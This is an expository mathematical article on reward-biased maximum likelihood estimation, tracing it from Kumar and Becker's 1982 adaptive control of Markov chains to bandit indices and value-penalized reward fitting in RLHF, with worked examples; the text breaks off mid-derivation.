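# Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Its Relation to Value-Penalized Reward Fitting in RLHF

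## Likelihood, value and learning from one's own actions

Reward-biased maximum likelihood estimation (RBMLE) fits a model of an unknown system for use in making decisions. Ordinary maximum likelihood picks the model that makes the recorded data most probable. RBMLE adds a term that favours models under which the best attainable reward is high. P. R. Kumar and A. Becker proposed it in 1982 for the control of unknown Markov chains. Since 2024, researchers who train language models on human preferences have used an objective of the same form, sometimes with the sign of the added term reversed.

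Both versions fit one formula. Choose the model $\theta$ that maximizes

$$\ell(\theta) + s\,\alpha\,J^\star(\theta), \qquad s=+1 \ \text{or}\ s=-1.$$

The log-likelihood $\ell(\theta)$ measures fit by summing the log-probability that $\theta$ gives to each observation. The optimal value $J^\star(\theta)$ is the highest expected reward achievable if $\theta$ were true. The bias weight $\alpha>0$ sets how much fit to trade for a change in value. With $s=+1$ the formula is RBMLE, which moves the estimate towards models with higher optimal value, while $s=-1$ moves it away from them. When the unknown $\theta$ is itself a reward function $r$, we call the negative version value-penalized reward fitting.

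Papers write the positive version in different ways. *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Hung, Hsieh and colleagues, 2020) adds $\alpha(t)J^\star(\theta)$ to the log-likelihood, as above, with a weight that changes over time. *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (Mete, Singh and colleagues, 2020) gives the 1982 proposal as the likelihood times $f(J^\star(\theta))^{\alpha(t)}$, where $f$ is any strictly increasing function. In logarithms, the extra factor becomes $\alpha(t)\log f(J^\star(\theta))$, so $f=\exp$ recovers the sum. *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Neural Contextual Bandits* (2022) multiplies the likelihood by $J^\star(\theta)^{\alpha(t)}$, which adds $\alpha(t)\log J^\star(\theta)$ to the log-likelihood. These estimators differ at any finite time, but all of them favor parameters with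 larger $J^\star(\theta)$.

### Acting on an estimate

The usual setting for such problems is a Markov decision process, which the older control literature calls a controlled Markov chain. At each step the system is in a state $x$, the learner takes an action $u$ and collects a reward $r(x,u)$, and the system moves to a state $y$ with probability $p(x,y,u)$. A policy is a rule, possibly random, for picking an action in each state. A policy's average reward is its long-run reward per step, and $J^\star(\theta)$ is the largest average reward any policy reaches under transition probabilities $\theta$. Other settings use a discounted sum of rewards or a total over a fixed number of steps, and $J^\star$ is then the largest value of that quantity. A bandit is the special case with a single state. The learner chooses among several actions, called arms, each with an unknown mean reward, and $J^\star$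 is the largest of these means.

An everyday bandit is the choice of where to eat lunch. Suppose a town has two cafés, an old one and a new one, and a diner wants to know the chance of a good lunch at each, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. She has eaten 100 times at the old café, and 60 of the lunches were good. She has eaten once at the new café, and the lunch was bad. The log-likelihood is

$$60\log\theta_1+40\log(1-\theta_1)+\log(1-\theta_2),$$

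and it peaks at $\theta_1=0.6$ and $\theta_2=0$.

The obvious way to use these estimates is to act as if they were true, which is called certainty equivalence. The diner then goes to the old café every day and gathers no more data about the new one, so her estimate for the new café stays at zero even if the true figure is 0.8. In *The RBMLE method for Reinforcement Learning*, Mete, Singh and Kumar describe the general difficulty as a conflict between two jobs that the same actions have to do, earning reward now (exploitation) and collecting enough information to earn it later (exploration).

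Regret puts a number on the cost. Over $T$ steps it is

$$T\,J^\star(\theta_{\text{true}})-\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t,$$

the reward of someone who knew the best policy from the start, minus the reward the learner expects to collect. If the true chances are 0.6 and 0.8, the diner loses a fifth of a good lunch per day and her regret after $T$ days is $0.2\,T$. A learner whose regret grows more slowly than $T$ reaches the best average reward in the end. How much more slowly is a finer matter, and average reward alone can't settle it, since two learners with the same long-run average may have lost very different amounts on the way.

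With the bias added, at $s=+1$ and $\alpha=10$, leaving both estimates at their maximum-likelihood values scores $10\times0.6=6$, measured from the peak of the log-likelihood. Raising the old café's estimate to 0.62 scores about 6.1, but raising it much further lowers the score, because the estimate is based on 100 lunches. The new café's estimate is based on only one bad lunch. Raising $\theta_2$ to 0.9 lowers the log-likelihood by $\log 10\approx2.3$ and makes the value term 9, for a score of 6.7. The biased estimate therefore puts the new café at 0.9, and the diner goes back. If the lunches there are bad, the estimate comes down as the evidence accumulates. The choice depends heavily on the weight, since with $\alpha=5$ she would have stayed at the old café.

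### Optimism and pessimism

The diner has just used optimism, which means resolving uncertainty in favour of higher values in order to explore. Most of the literature instead implements optimism with a confidence set, the set of models whose log-likelihood is within a stated distance of the maximum.

*Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) shows that, for a finite list $\Theta$ of candidate models, a set of width $\log(|\Theta|/\delta)$ has probability at least $1-\delta$ of containing the true model at every time step. The proof uses the ratio of any fixed rival's likelihood to that of the true model. This ratio starts at 1, and under the true model its expected next value equals its present value. A non-negative process with these properties has probability at most $1/c$ of ever reaching $c$. Setting $c=|\Theta|/\delta$ and summing over the rivals gives the result.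 With 1,000 candidates and $\delta=0.05$, the width is $\log 20{,}000$, or about 9.9, so the true model drops out only if some rival makes the data more than 20,000 times as probable. The argument also holds when the learner chooses its own actions. For infinite model classes, *Unified Algorithms for RL with Decision-Estimation Coefficients* (2022) replaces the count with a measure of the size of the class.

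An optimistic learner searches the confidence set for the model with the highest optimal value and follows the policy that is best for that model. Liu, Netrapalli and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic MLE*, prove that this method finds near-optimal policies from a polynomial number of samples for a wide range of problems, including many where the learner only partly observes the state. For the diner, a set of width 3 allows the new café any chance up to 0.95 and the old one at most 0.71, so she tries the new one.

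When no new data will come, the standard advice is pessimism, which resolves uncertainty in favour of lower values so as not to rely on errors. Suppose instead that the one lunch at the new café was good, and that the diner must now commit to a single café for a year. Maximum likelihood puts the new café at 1 after just one meal. An optimist would normally discover an overestimate by going back, but this diner would discover it too late to switch. With the same width of 3, the worst case is 0.05 for the new café and 0.48 for the old, so a pessimistic diner stays with the old one. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, remark that pessimism resembles optimism but "works for drastically different reasons". Optimism leads the learner to collect the data she lacks, while pessimism lets her do well with data that cover only some of the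 options, provided they cover a good one.

Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, prove a guarantee of this kind using a constraint on the class of models. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to preference data. They construct a confidence set of reward functions and search for the policy whose worst case over that set is best. *OPRIDE* (2026) also builds a confidence set around the maximum likelihood estimate, and uses pessimistic values to narrow down the candidate policies before choosing which comparisons to ask for.

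Adding a bias weight is closely related to using a confidence set. Suppose $\theta_\alpha$ maximizes $\ell+\alpha J^\star$. No model that fits at least as well can have a higher optimal value, since its $\ell+\alpha J^\star$ would then be higher too. So $\theta_\alpha$ is the most optimistic member of a confidence set whose width is the gap between the maximum log-likelihood and that of $\theta_\alpha$. In the first lunch example this gap was 2.3, and a set of width 2.3 allows the new café a value of up to 0.9. With a confidence set, one chooses the width, which determines the trade-off between fit and value, whereas with a bias weight one chooses the trade-off directly and the width follows.

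The match is looser for pessimism. The same argument shows that the maximizer of $\ell-\alpha J^\star$ has the lowest optimal value among models that fit at least as well. But pessimistic methods usually choose the policy with the best worst case (a maximum over policies of a minimum over models), while a penalty on $J^\star$ lowers the value of whichever policy is best for each model (a minimum over models of a maximum over policies). These can lead to different choices. In the second lunch example, with $\alpha=10$, the penalty lowers the new café's estimate from 1 to about 0.58, exactly equal to the old café's. The penalty usefully stops the lucky lunch from deciding the choice, but the tie means that the fitted model doesn't favor either café.

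The main reason to use a bias is that confidence sets are hard to compute with. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that their search over policies and rewards is computationally hard in general, and suggest replacing the constraint with a penalty in practice. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same problem in language models, for which nobody has a tractable way to build confidence intervals.

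### Rewards inferred from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. The model is a policy $\pi(y\mid x)$, the probability of a response $y$ given a prompt $x$. In the simplest treatment, the whole response counts as one action, so the problem is a bandit whose arms depend on the prompt. Annotators see two responses and say which they prefer, so the learner does not observe a numerical reward for either one.

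The Bradley-Terry model connects such choices to a reward function $r$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give even odds, a lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. If $y_+$ is the preferred response in each comparison and $y_-$ the other, the preference log-likelihood is

$$\ell(r)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(r(x^i,y^i_+)-r(x^i,y^i_-)\big).$$

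Mei and colleagues sum the log-likelihood over the comparisons, as here, while Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) average it in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The choice doesn't affect plain maximum likelihood, but it changes the scale of a bias weight. With 10,000 comparisons, a weight of 0.01 used with the average is equivalent to a weight of 100 used with the sum.

Developers then adjust the policy to earn a high reward without straying far from a starting model, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The quantity they maximize is

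$$J(r,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise, and $\beta>0$ sets how strongly departures from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are penalized. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the term is needed because the learned reward is accurate only on text similar to its training data.

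This maximization has an exact solution. Write $Z(r,x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and define

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(r,x)}.$$

For each prompt, the expected reward minus the KL term rearranges to $\beta\log Z(r,x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$. Only the KL part depends on $\pi$, and it vanishes at $\pi=\pi_r$. So $\pi_r$ is the optimal policy, and the optimal value is

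$$J^\star(r)=\max_\pi J(r,\pi)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\log Z(r,x)\big].$$

The factor $\beta$ is missing from the middle lines of Mei and colleagues' derivation but appears in their final expression. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and have rewards of 1 and 0, then with $\beta=1$ the optimal policy gives the better response 73% of the time, and $J^\star=0.62$.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, runs the solution backwards. Solving for the reward gives

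$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(r,x).$$

Put this into the preference likelihood. The awkward term $\beta\log Z(r,x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels, and what remains depends on the policy alone:

$$\max_\pi\ \sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^i_+\mid x^i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^i_+\mid x^i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^i_-\mid x^i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^i_-\mid x^i)}\right).$$

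DPO can therefore train the language model directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop. When the policy class is rich enough, it returns the policy that is optimal for the maximum likelihood reward. It does not account for uncertainty in that reward, an approach called certainty equivalence in the older terminology.

### The missing zero

The cancellation that makes DPO work also causes trouble for any objective with $J^\star$ in it. Take a reward function $r$ and add a constant for each prompt, $r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+c(x)$. Every reward difference stays the same, so $\ell(r')=\ell(r)$, whatever the data. The optimal policy stays the same too, because the factor $e^{c(x)/\beta}$ appears both above and below the line in $\pi_r$. Rafailov and colleagues prove both facts and conclude, reasonably for their purpose, that any member of such a family of rewards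 will do. The optimal value, however, moves:

$$J^\star(r')=J^\star(r)+\mathbb{E}_x[c(x)].$$

In the example with two responses, rewards of 6 and 5 fit the comparisons exactly as well as 1 and 0 and lead to the same policy, but $J^\star$ rises from 0.62 to 5.62. So unless the additive constants in the reward are fixed, $\ell(r)+s\alpha J^\star(r)$ has no maximum under either sign, because it grows without limit as one adds larger constants when $s=+1$ or subtracts them when $s=-1$.

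Some convention has to fix the zero of the reward, and the choice determines whether the bias term has any effect. In a proof, Rafailov and colleagues subtract $\beta\log Z(r,x)$ from the reward at each prompt, which makes $J^\star$ zero for every reward function, so a bias term of any size has no effect. Mei and colleagues set the average reward to zero under a fixed distribution of responses, which they call a calibration policy, and the bias then does have an effect. Zhan and colleagues, working with confidence sets, subtract the expected reward of a reference distribution for the same reason.

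Kumar and Becker did not have to choose a zero for the reward. In their problem, the reward for each state and action is known and the transition probabilities are not, so every candidate model has a definite optimal value. In the preference problem, the reward is unknown, and its optimal value has no meaning until someone chooses a zero. The formula at the start of this section covers both problems, and Mei and colleagues name the 1982 method as one of their motivations. This leaves open whether the preference version is the 1982 method with a new likelihood or a different method with a similar form.

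## Adaptive control of Markov chains, 1974 to 1990

Kumar and Becker's bias was a response to two earlier results about certainty equivalence. Petr Mandl proved the favourable one in 1974. He showed that, under certainty equivalence, the maximum likelihood estimate of an unknown Markov chain converges to the truth, and that the average reward reaches its optimum, provided the candidate models satisfy an identifiability condition. In the form that Mete and colleagues give, any two candidates $\theta_1\neq\theta_2$ must satisfy

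$$p_{\theta_1}(x,\cdot,u)\neq p_{\theta_2}(x,\cdot,u)\qquad\text{for every state } x \text{ and action } u.$$

Under this condition, the learner gets evidence about every candidate at every step, whatever action she takes. Suppose there are finitely many states, actions and candidates. Let $\kappa$ be the smallest KL divergence between the true distribution of the next state and the distribution under a wrong candidate. The condition makes $\kappa$ positive. Each step then lowers the log-likelihood of each wrong candidate, relative to the truth, by at least $\kappa$ on average. After $t$ steps the deficit is at least about $\kappa t$, and chance fluctuations are too small to offset it, so the learner never needs to explore on purpose.

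Few decision problems meet this condition. Mete and colleagues point out that even bandits violate it, since lunch at a familiar café has the same chance of being good under every hypothesis about a new one. *Learning to Detect an Odd Restless Markov Arm with a Trembling Hand* (2021) reports that Doshi and Shreve later weakened the condition slightly, using estimates that nearly maximize the likelihood, and that it is unclear whether either condition is enough when the chain has infinitely many states.

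### Right about the actions taken

Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, dropped Mandl's condition and asked what the estimate converges to without it. They assumed a finite list of candidates that includes the truth and attached to each candidate $\theta$ a policy $\phi_\theta$, chosen in advance. At each step the learner follows the policy attached to her current maximum likelihood estimate. Borkar and Varaiya proved that the estimate converges to some candidate $\theta_\infty$ for which

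$$p_{\theta_\infty}\big(x,y,\phi_{\theta_\infty}(x)\big)=p_{\theta_{\text{true}}}\big(x,y,\phi_{\theta_\infty}(x)\big)\qquad\text{for all } x,y.$$

The limiting model correctly describes what happens under the policy in use but may be wrong about everything else. This property is called closed-loop identification, because engineers call a system running under its controller a closed loop.

This also follows from the likelihood ratio used in the confidence sets. Let $\Lambda_t(\theta)$ be the ratio of $\theta$'s likelihood to the true model's after $t$ transitions. Each new transition multiplies it by $p_\theta(x,y,u)/p_{\theta_{\text{true}}}(x,y,u)$. Since the ratio is non-negative and its expected value never rises under the true model, it converges to a finite limit with probability 1. If the limit is zero, the true model's likelihood eventually exceeds $\theta$'s by enough that the learner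 stops choosing $\theta$. If the limit is positive, the factors must tend to 1. Because they can take only finitely many values, they eventually all equal 1, so $\theta$ and the true model assign the same probability to every transition that still occurs. The ratios between the remaining candidates then stay fixed, and with a fixed rule for ties, the estimate and the policy stay fixed too. If that policy keeps visiting every state, every transition that is possible under it recurs, and the identity follows.

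The problem already appears with two arms. (The example and its arithmetic are our own.) The learner knows that arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. Arm B gives a reward of 1 with probability either 0.4 or 0.8, but the learner doesn't know which. This becomes a Markov chain if the state records whether the last play gave a reward. The reward then depends on the state in a known way, and only the transition probabilities are uncertain.

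Suppose she plays B first and it fails. A failure has probability 0.6 if B is 0.4 and 0.2 if B is 0.8, so the log-likelihood of "0.8" is lower by $\ln 3\approx1.10$. She then plays A, the best arm under "0.4". A's results have the same probability under both candidates, so the difference stays at 1.10 and she never tries B again. If B is really 0.8, she loses 0.2 per play from then on. She also abandons B if it succeeds once and then fails, because that sequence has probability 0.24 under "0.4" and 0.16 under "0.8". When B is really 0.8, a learner who starts with B therefore abandons it for good within two plays with probability $0.2+0.8\times0.2=0.36$.

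The same problem occurs outside bandits. In *Adaptive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, Campi and Kumar (1998) recall counterexamples for both controlled Markov chains and linear systems in which certainty equivalence performs strictly suboptimally. A thesis titled *Adaptive Control of Markov Chains* interprets the points where certainty equivalence can settle as equilibria of a game. The bandit example fits that description well, because no further data count against "0.4" while the learner plays only A, and no policy looks better than playing A if "0.4" is assumed.

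### An error in one direction

Borkar and Varaiya's theorem concerns prediction, and its policies need not perform well. In *A new family of optimal adaptive controllers for Markov chains*, Kumar and Becker (1982) wanted a controller that performs as well as if the transition probabilities were known. Their key observation comes from taking $\phi_\theta$ to be the optimal policy for $\theta$ and asking what closed-loop identification then implies about value.

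Write $J(\phi,\theta)$ for the average reward of policy $\phi$ when $\theta$ is the true model, and $\phi_\infty$ for the policy that is optimal for the limiting estimate $\theta_\infty$. Then

$$J^\star(\theta_\infty)=J(\phi_\infty,\theta_\infty)=J(\phi_\infty,\theta_{\text{true}})\le J^\star(\theta_{\text{true}}).$$

The first equality holds because $\phi_\infty$ is optimal for $\theta_\infty$. The second holds because the two models have the same transition probabilities under $\phi_\infty$, so the chain spends the same share of its time in each state under both, and the reward for each state and action is known. The inequality holds because no policy can earn a higher average reward on the true system than its optimal policy.

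So the optimal value under the limiting estimate never exceeds the true optimal value. If the two are equal, $\phi_\infty$ is optimal for the true system. Whenever certainty equivalence settles on a suboptimal policy, the estimate's optimal value is too low. In the two-arm example, the estimate puts the best attainable reward at 0.6 when it is really 0.8. The learner can't detect this error from the rewards it receives, because A yields the 0.6 per play that it expects.

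An overestimate can't last in the same way, because the learner acts on it. If she wrongly believes that B gives a reward with probability 0.8, she plays B and sees a reward only 40% of the time. This asymmetry depends on her gathering new data with the policy that is best under her estimate. In a fixed data set, the usual error is an overestimate.

### The bias and its two conditions

Since the lasting errors all lie on one side, Kumar and Becker pushed the estimate towards the other. Their estimate $\theta_t$ maximizes the reward-biased objective $\ell_t(\theta)+\alpha(t)J^\star(\theta)$, with a weight that must satisfy two conditions:

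$$\alpha(t)\to\infty,\qquad \frac{\alpha(t)}{t}\to0.$$ The original paper measures performance by average cost, so its bias favours models with a low optimal cost, but the argument is the same. The controller still uses certainty equivalence, and only the estimate has changed.

In the two-arm example, the optimal value is 0.6 if B is 0.4 and 0.8 if B is 0.8. With $\alpha(t)=3\ln t$, the bias therefore favours the estimate 0.8 for B by $0.2\times3\ln t=0.6\ln t$. This exceeds the deficit of 1.10 from $t=7$ onwards, so the learner goes back to B.

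If B is really 0.8, each play now reduces the deficit by 0.33 on average, and she usually stays with B. If B is really 0.4, each play adds

$$0.6\ln3-0.4\ln2\approx0.38$$

to the deficit on average. She soon returns to A and waits until $0.6\ln t$ has caught up again. The deficit therefore keeps pace with $0.6\ln t$, which means that she tries B about $(0.6/0.38)\ln t\approx1.57\ln t$ times. That comes to about 11 tries in the first thousand plays and 22 in the first million, at an average cost of 0.2 each.

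If $\alpha(t)$ stays at 10 instead of growing without limit, the bias in favour of "0.8" is worth 2. This outweighs one failure, but two failures in a row produce a deficit of 2.20, and the learner never plays B again. If B is really 0.8, the first two plays both fail with probability 0.04. With a larger constant, the run of failures must be longer and is less likely, but some finite run always suffices, so the probability of a permanent mistake stays above zero.

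If $\alpha(t)$ instead grows in proportion to $t$, the learner's optimism permanently lowers her average reward. With $\alpha(t)=t$ and B really 0.4, the bias toward "0.8" is $0.2\,t$, and she needs about $0.52\,t$ plays of B to gather enough evidence to outweigh it. She therefore plays the worse arm about 52% of the time, and her average reward settles at about 0.5 rather than 0.6. If $\alpha(t)=2t$, she plays B practically all the time, because the evidence can't accumulate as fast as the bias.

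### Why the average reward is optimal

The general proof has the same structure as the example. It assumes that the list of candidate models is finite and includes the true one, and that every policy eventually visits every state. It also assumes that the learner revises her estimate only at the start of each block of steps, with blocks long enough for the chain to reach any state. These periodic updates prevent her from repeatedly choosing a false model and dropping it before reaching the state where its predictions fail. Mete, Singh and Kumar describe a version with such updates in *The Reward Biased Method*.

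Take a candidate $\theta$ with an optimal value below the true one. The learner can choose it only if it scores at least as well as the truth, which requires

$$\ell_t(\theta)-\ell_t(\theta_{\text{true}})\ \ge\ \alpha(t)\big[J^\star(\theta_{\text{true}})-J^\star(\theta)\big].$$

The left side is $\ln\Lambda_t(\theta)$, which stays bounded above because $\Lambda_t(\theta)$ converges to a finite limit. The right side grows without bound, which requires $\alpha(t)\to\infty$. After some finite time the learner therefore never chooses $\theta$ again. Campi and Kumar explain that a mild bias is enough because each wrong candidate can gain only a finite advantage in fit over the truth, and with finitely many candidates the largest advantage is also finite.

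The next case is a candidate that is wrong about the transitions under its own policy. This includes every candidate whose optimal value is too high, since one that predicted those transitions correctly could not have a value above the true optimum. Each block in which the learner uses such a model lowers the model's log-likelihood relative to the truth by at least some fixed amount on average. She can return to it only while the total deficit is smaller than its advantage from the bias, which is at most a constant times $\alpha(t)$. The number of blocks in which she uses it is therefore at most of order $\alpha(t)$. Because $\alpha(t)/t\to0$, these blocks take up a vanishing share of the time. *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Neural Contextual Bandits* outlines Kumar and Becker's proof starting from the same fact, that the bias becomes negligible relative to the likelihood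 for large $t$.

In all the other blocks, the chosen model $\theta_t$ has an optimal value no lower than the true one and is right about its own policy $\phi_t$. So

$$J^\star(\theta_{\text{true}})\le J^\star(\theta_t)=J(\phi_t,\theta_t)=J(\phi_t,\theta_{\text{true}})\le J^\star(\theta_{\text{true}}).$$

The two ends are equal, so everything between them is equal too, and $\phi_t$ is optimal for the true system. The learner may keep switching between optimal policies, but this doesn't lower her average reward, because when every policy visits every state, an optimal policy must take an optimal action in each state. Her average reward therefore converges to $J^\star(\theta_{\text{true}})$.

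The proof does not show that the estimate converges to the true model. Mete and colleagues write that it converges on average over time, but this requires a further condition. Suppose B's chance of giving a reward is either 0.4 or 0.5. Arm A is best in both cases, so the optimal value is 0.6 under both candidates and the bias favours neither. A learner who starts with A plays it forever and gets the optimal reward, but never finds out which candidate is true.

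The bias explores more sparingly than the other standard remedy, which is to probe the system on purpose. Campi and Kumar describe probing by adding small random disturbances to the control or by occasionally breaking the control loop. The disturbances have to be small or rare enough not to worsen long-run performance. A learner who probes at random will keep trying B even when neither candidate would make it worth playing, whereas a learner who uses the bias returns to B only when some candidate would allow a better optimum.

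The assumption that the list includes the truth matters. Suppose the candidates for B are 0.5 and 0.95 while its true chance is 0.7. B is better than A, but each play of B lowers the log-likelihood of 0.95 relative to 0.5 by about $0.3\ln10-0.7\ln1.9\approx0.24$ on average. The learner concludes that B's chance is 0.5 and goes back to A, trying B only on the order of $\alpha(t)$ times. She loses 0.1 on almost every play. The bias can't help her because no candidate both fits the results from B and makes B the better arm. Borkar and Varaiya had already briefly discussed what happens to plain certainty equivalence when the truth is missing from the list.

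### Beyond a finite list

Later the same year, Kumar and Lin (1982), in *Optimal adaptive controllers for unknown Markov chains*, removed the need for a finite list of candidate models. They remark that in practice it is hard to find a finite set of models that is guaranteed to include the true one. Their controller needs no prior information about the transition probabilities except which transitions are impossible, which is usually known from building the model. It still attains the optimal average cost. For chains with finitely many states, this prevents the failure with 0.5 and 0.95, since the candidates now always include the true probabilities.

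The extension is difficult because the argument from finitely many finite advantages no longer applies. For example, after $n$ tosses of a coin, the best-fitting probability has some advantage in log-likelihood over the true one. This advantage stays bounded for any fixed alternative, but the best-fitting alternative changes from toss to toss. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the peaks of its advantage grow like $\ln\ln n$, and a bias that merely tends to infinity might grow too slowly to outweigh them. Campi and Kumar faced the same problem in linear systems with quadratic costs and unknown matrices from a continuous set. They solved it with a comparison model that approaches the true one while keeping the advantage of every alternative bounded. Their bias weight must also grow more slowly than $\log t$, a much tighter limit than $\alpha(t)/t\to0$.

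Borkar and Varaiya (1982), in *Identification and adaptive control of Markov chains*, also extended plain certainty equivalence to chains with countably many states and an unknown parameter from a compact set. In 1990 Borkar showed that a variant of the biased scheme is optimal in a comparable setting, with countably many states and compact sets of actions and parameters. By then the method was known as the "Kumar-Becker-Lin scheme".

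Mete and colleagues list the other cases for which researchers proved average optimality. Becker and Kumar treated Bernoulli bandits in 1981, where the method reduces to a simple index for each arm. Kumar covered more general state spaces in 1983, again with a finite list of candidates. Borkar in 1991 and Duncan, Pasik-Duncan and Stettner in 1994 extended the method to controlled diffusions, systems that move continuously under random noise. Diffusions did not strictly require the bias, however. Duncan, Pasik-Duncan and Stettner (1998) used a randomized form of certainty equivalence instead, with a finite grid of parameter values and a finite family of nearly optimal controls. It gives almost optimal performance for diffusions and for two kinds of discrete-time process, one of them only partly observed.

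### What average optimality leaves open

The 1982 guarantee, that regret grows more slowly than $T$, is weak, as some of the weights it permits show. One is $\alpha(t)=\ln\ln t$, which tends to infinity and, divided by $t$, tends to zero. In the two-arm example, this weight's bias in favour of "0.8" first exceeds 1.10 when $\ln t$ passes 243, so the learner tries B a second time only after more than $10^{105}$ plays. Her long-run average is still optimal. With $\alpha(t)=\sqrt t$ and B really 0.4, she tries B about 520 times in a million plays, compared with 22 for $3\ln t$.

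It would be natural to conclude that $3\ln t$ is a good choice. For these two arms it isn't, and the trouble comes from the case where B is really 0.8. Imagine that B has a run of bad luck and performs for a long time like a 0.4 arm. The learner then treats it like one. By time $T$ she has tried it only about $1.57\ln T$ times, and the results since the first failure count against "0.8" by up to $0.6\ln T$. If B is 0.8, the probability of such a run is about $e^{-0.6\ln T}=T^{-0.6}$. It costs her nearly $0.2\,T$, so it contributes about

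$$0.2\,T\times T^{-0.6}=0.2\,T^{0.4}$$

to her expected regret. At a million plays this is roughly a 1 in 4,000 chance of losing 200,000, or about 50 in expectation. If B is really 0.4, her expected loss over the same million plays is only about 4.

Raising the weight to $5\ln t$ reduces the probability of the bad run to about $1/T$, and expected regret then grows no faster than a multiple of $\ln T$ in either case. However, B is tried more often when it is the worse arm, about $2.62\ln T$ times instead of $1.57\ln T$. (These calculations are also our own.) Both weights satisfy Kumar and Becker's conditions, which provide no basis for choosing between them. Mete and colleagues note that a finer analysis of regret can suggest how to choose $\alpha(t)$.

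In 1982, control theorists judged a controller by its long-run average performance. Lai and Robbins introduced regret as a criterion only in 1985. Others soon applied it to controlled Markov chains, and *Asymptotically efficient adaptive allocation schemes for controlled Markov chains* (1989) again assumes a finite parameter space. Nobody studied the regret of the reward-biased method until 2019, when researchers returned to the method in the setting of bandits.

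## Bandit algorithms, 1981 to 2022

The bandit version of the method is older than the paper on Markov chains. In a technical report of January 1981, Becker and Kumar applied the reward bias to arms whose reward is either 0 or 1. They found that the learner can compute one number for each arm, called its index, from that arm's record alone, and then play the arm with the largest index. In *Exploration Through Reward Biasing* (2020), Liu, Hsieh and colleagues derived such indices for a much wider range of rewards and proved the first bounds on the method's regret.

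### One number per arm

Suppose there are $K$ arms with mean rewards $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K$, so that the optimal value is the largest of these means. The order of two maximizations doesn't matter, which gives

$$\max_\theta\Big\{\ell(\theta)+\alpha\max_a\theta_a\Big\}=\max_a\,\max_\theta\big\{\ell(\theta)+\alpha\,\theta_a\big\}.$$

On the right-hand side, the bias applies to one arm at a time. Each play adds a term to the log-likelihood that involves only the arm played, so when the bias applies to arm $a$, the other arms keep their maximum likelihood estimates. After subtracting the maximum log-likelihood, the inner maximum depends only on the data from arm $a$ and serves as that arm's index. The arm with the largest index also has the highest mean under the biased estimate, because if another arm had a higher estimated mean, moving the bias to that arm would raise the objective.

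Liu and colleagues work with exponential families, in which the log-density of a reward $x$ is $\eta x-F(\eta)$ plus a term that doesn't involve $\eta$. The parameter $\eta$ rises with the mean. It is the log-odds of success for a Bernoulli arm, and $\theta/\sigma^2$ for a Gaussian arm with variance $\sigma^2$. They attach the bias to $\eta$ instead of the mean, which the 1982 proposal allows, since it accepts any increasing function of the optimal value. After $N$ plays with total reward $S$, the objective for an arm is

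$$S\eta-NF(\eta)+\alpha\eta=(S+\alpha)\,\eta-NF(\eta).$$

So the bias has the same effect as $\alpha$ extra units of reward collected in the same number of plays, and the estimated mean rises from $S/N$ to $(S+\alpha)/N$. For a Bernoulli arm, it is as if $\alpha$ of the failures had been successes. If $p=S/N$ and $H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$, the index is

$$N\left[H(p)-H\!\left(p+\frac{\alpha}{N}\right)\right].$$

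If an arm has fewer than $\alpha$ failures to convert into successes, the objective has no finite maximum, and the learner ought to play that arm. The published formula instead caps $p+\alpha/N$ at 1, which can reverse the choice. In the first lunch example, the diner has had 60 good lunches out of 100 at the old café and one bad lunch at the new one. With $\alpha=10$, the old café's index is about 6.2 and the new café's is $H(0)-H(1)=0$, so she avoids the new café, even though the bias was supposed to send her back there. The regret proof also requires the index to fall as an arm accumulates plays at the same sample mean, but the capped index $N\,H(p)$ rises. Giving an infinite index to any arm with fewer than $\alpha$ failures would restore the original objective.

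### The same quadratic, as penalty and as constraint

Gaussian rewards have no such boundary, and they give the simplest index. Let $\bar r$ be an arm's average reward over its $N$ plays. Measured from the peak, the arm's log-likelihood is $-N(\theta-\bar r)^2/2\sigma^2$, and the bias adds $\alpha\theta/\sigma^2$. (The bias weight on the mean itself is thus $\alpha/\sigma^2$, which equals $\alpha$ when $\sigma=1$.) Completing the square gives

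$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\left[\alpha\bar r+\frac{\alpha^2}{2N}-\frac N2\Big(\theta-\bar r-\frac{\alpha}{N}\Big)^2\right].$$

The squared term vanishes at $\theta=\bar r+\alpha/N$. Dividing what remains by $\alpha/\sigma^2$, which is the same for every arm, leaves the index

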